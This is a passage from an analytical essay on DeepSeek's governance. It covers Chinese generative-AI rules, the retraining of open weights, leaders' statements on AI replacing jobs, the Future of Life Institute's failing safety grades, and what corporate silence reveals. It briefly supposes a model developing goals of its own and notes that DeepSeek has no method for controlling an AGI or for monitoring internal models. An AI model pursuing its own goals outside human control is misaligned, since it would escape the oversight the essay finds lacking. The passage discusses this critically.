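Chinese law partly answers that question for companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires them to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also forbids output that incites people to subvert the state, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, among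 other things. Under Article 14, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, a provider must remove unlawful output, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and report the incident. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes regulators checking models by asking them about President Xi and other sensitive subjects. Neither Liang nor Chen has presented these values as DeepSeek's aim in their recorded statements. The R1 paper comes closest, with its rule about following local laws and policies, but that rule limits the filter's output and doesn't set a purpose.

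The law has much less influence over what people abroad do with a downloaded copy, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain it. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to avoid politically sensitive content, harmful speech and incitement to crime, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Jackson reports that DeepSeek doesn't appear to have taken part. A developer in another country could train R1 to discuss those political subjects freely, and DeepSeek couldn't prevent that either.

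Open access therefore leaves the choice to whoever runs the model, who is often not the person the model affects most. If a supermarket chain downloads a DeepSeek model and trains it to screen job applicants, the chain decides what the model selects for. An applicant can download her own copy and use it to improve her cover letter, but this gives her no say in how the chain screens her.

If a model had developed goals of its own, even the chain wouldn't benefit from open access, because every downloaded copy would have the same fault.

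### Do Chen and Liang disagree about jobs?

Chen warned that AI might take over most work within ten to twenty years and disrupt society. In May 2026, Liang told investors that an AI able to spend two months learning a job could replace more or less everyone. The statements are consistent, because Chen was describing what would probably happen if Liang succeeded. Both expected the change to come from a model that keeps learning in the real world.

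Chen and Liang drew different conclusions from it. Chen thought technology companies would have to warn people and later protect them, whereas Liang was showing investors how powerful continual learning would be. Some of this difference probably comes from their audiences. Chen was speaking in public, where a researcher has reason to show concern about workers, while Liang was raising money and had reason to show how large the market is.

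If AI becomes as cheap as Liang wants, Chen's forecast is more likely to come true. Many employers wouldn't bother to replace a clerk who earns 100,000 yuan a year with an AI that costs 90,000, but nearly all of them would if it cost 5,000. Cheap AI would also lower the price of many things the clerk buys, but she would no longer have her wages to pay for them.

Liang's policy of restraint is a partial answer to who gains. If DeepSeek keeps only a tiny share of the wealth that AI creates, other people get the rest. But the businesses that use the AI would benefit first, and they have no particular reason to share their savings with the clerks they dismissed.

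The Future of Life Institute thinks a company trying to build AGI should explain how it would prevent extreme concentrations of power and distribute the benefits if AI replaced human workers. It found no such strategy from DeepSeek. The company has published no plan for mass job loss, the danger that a DeepSeek speaker has described in most detail, and the December policy doesn't cover unemployment.

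### Failing grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. For its 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares DeepSeek's 2026 results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
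| Risk assessment | D | F |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | F |
| Existential safety (preparing for extreme risks) | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D- |
| Overall | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

An A is worth 4.0 on the scale used for the overall scores. xAI and Mistral also failed, and no company scored above a C+. DeepSeek's lower score doesn't prove that it became less careful, because the experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute had added two indicators on safety incidents and military use.

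The institute gave this grade partly because it found no public strategy for existential risk and no plan for monitoring the models that DeepSeek's own staff use. It also counted research papers that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and found 46 from Anthropic, 4 from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek. The count leaves out the documentation that companies publish with their models, and R1's long safety report evidently didn't qualify.

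The institute criticised leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But it gave Z.ai and Alibaba the same three recommendations as DeepSeek, word for word, so this was a judgement on Chinese developers generally. One indicator also records whether a company's leaders endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute published, which counts against companies that simply disagree with the statement.

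The institute collected its evidence before the investor transcript leaked and half a year before DeepSeek published its risk policy. It had recommended that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework, and the policy partly does this, so DeepSeek's grade for frameworks would probably be higher if the institute considered the new evidence. The F for existential safety would be harder to improve, because DeepSeek could fully follow its rule on publishing weights and still have no method for controlling an AGI on its own computers.

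### What can silence show?

Someone's silence about a danger is good evidence that they aren't worried only if a worried person would probably have spoken. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Liang fears a catastrophe. Suppose also that a founder with such fears would mention them unprompted in one investor meeting out of four, and a founder without them never would. If Liang doesn't mention them in a meeting, the chance that he has them falls to about 43 percent. If a fearful founder would mention them in half of such meetings, the chance falls to 33 percent.

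These numbers are invented, but they show why the Waves interviews are such weak evidence. A founder answering business questions might raise the end of humanity one time in ten, and at that rate his silence would lower the chance only to 47 percent. Several silences also count for less than several independent measurements would, because a reserved man may keep quiet every time for the same reason.

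The institute sent every company a survey on testing, internal use of models and protection for whistleblowers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed it and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral didn't respond. A company with good safety practices has an obvious reason to describe them, so DeepSeek's failure to respond is stronger evidence than silence when nobody has asked.

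Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek was being cautious. The institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval, and the company may have applied the same rule to a foreign campaign group. However, Z.ai did answer, although it is also a Chinese company.

DeepSeek may also be doing things it doesn't talk about, like the unpublished risk evaluation that Chang and Hsiao describe. The institute notes that the company has a head of AI governance, who spoke about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference in September 2025. That DeepSeek hasn't published a plan is good evidence that it hasn't made a public commitment, but much weaker evidence that nobody there has a plan.

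### Panel remarks and an unwritten vision

Chen's call for technology companies to protect people doesn't bind DeepSeek, because a senior researcher can't commit his employer by recommending something to the whole industry on a panel. But his warning shows that someone senior at DeepSeek had thought about mass unemployment by November 2025, so the company couldn't later claim that nobody there had foreseen it.

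Liang has the authority to commit the company, but the vision he described to investors is unwritten, so nobody could show that DeepSeek had abandoned it. The vision can still influence his colleagues, since people who share an attitude often make similar decisions without written rules.

The lack of a written version will matter more if Liang gets the AI he wants. New employees can pick up an unwritten vision by working alongside people who hold it, but a model that builds its own successor can learn about DeepSeek's goodwill only from its instructions and training. Someone will first have to decide what that goodwill requires when the landlord and the tenant want different things.
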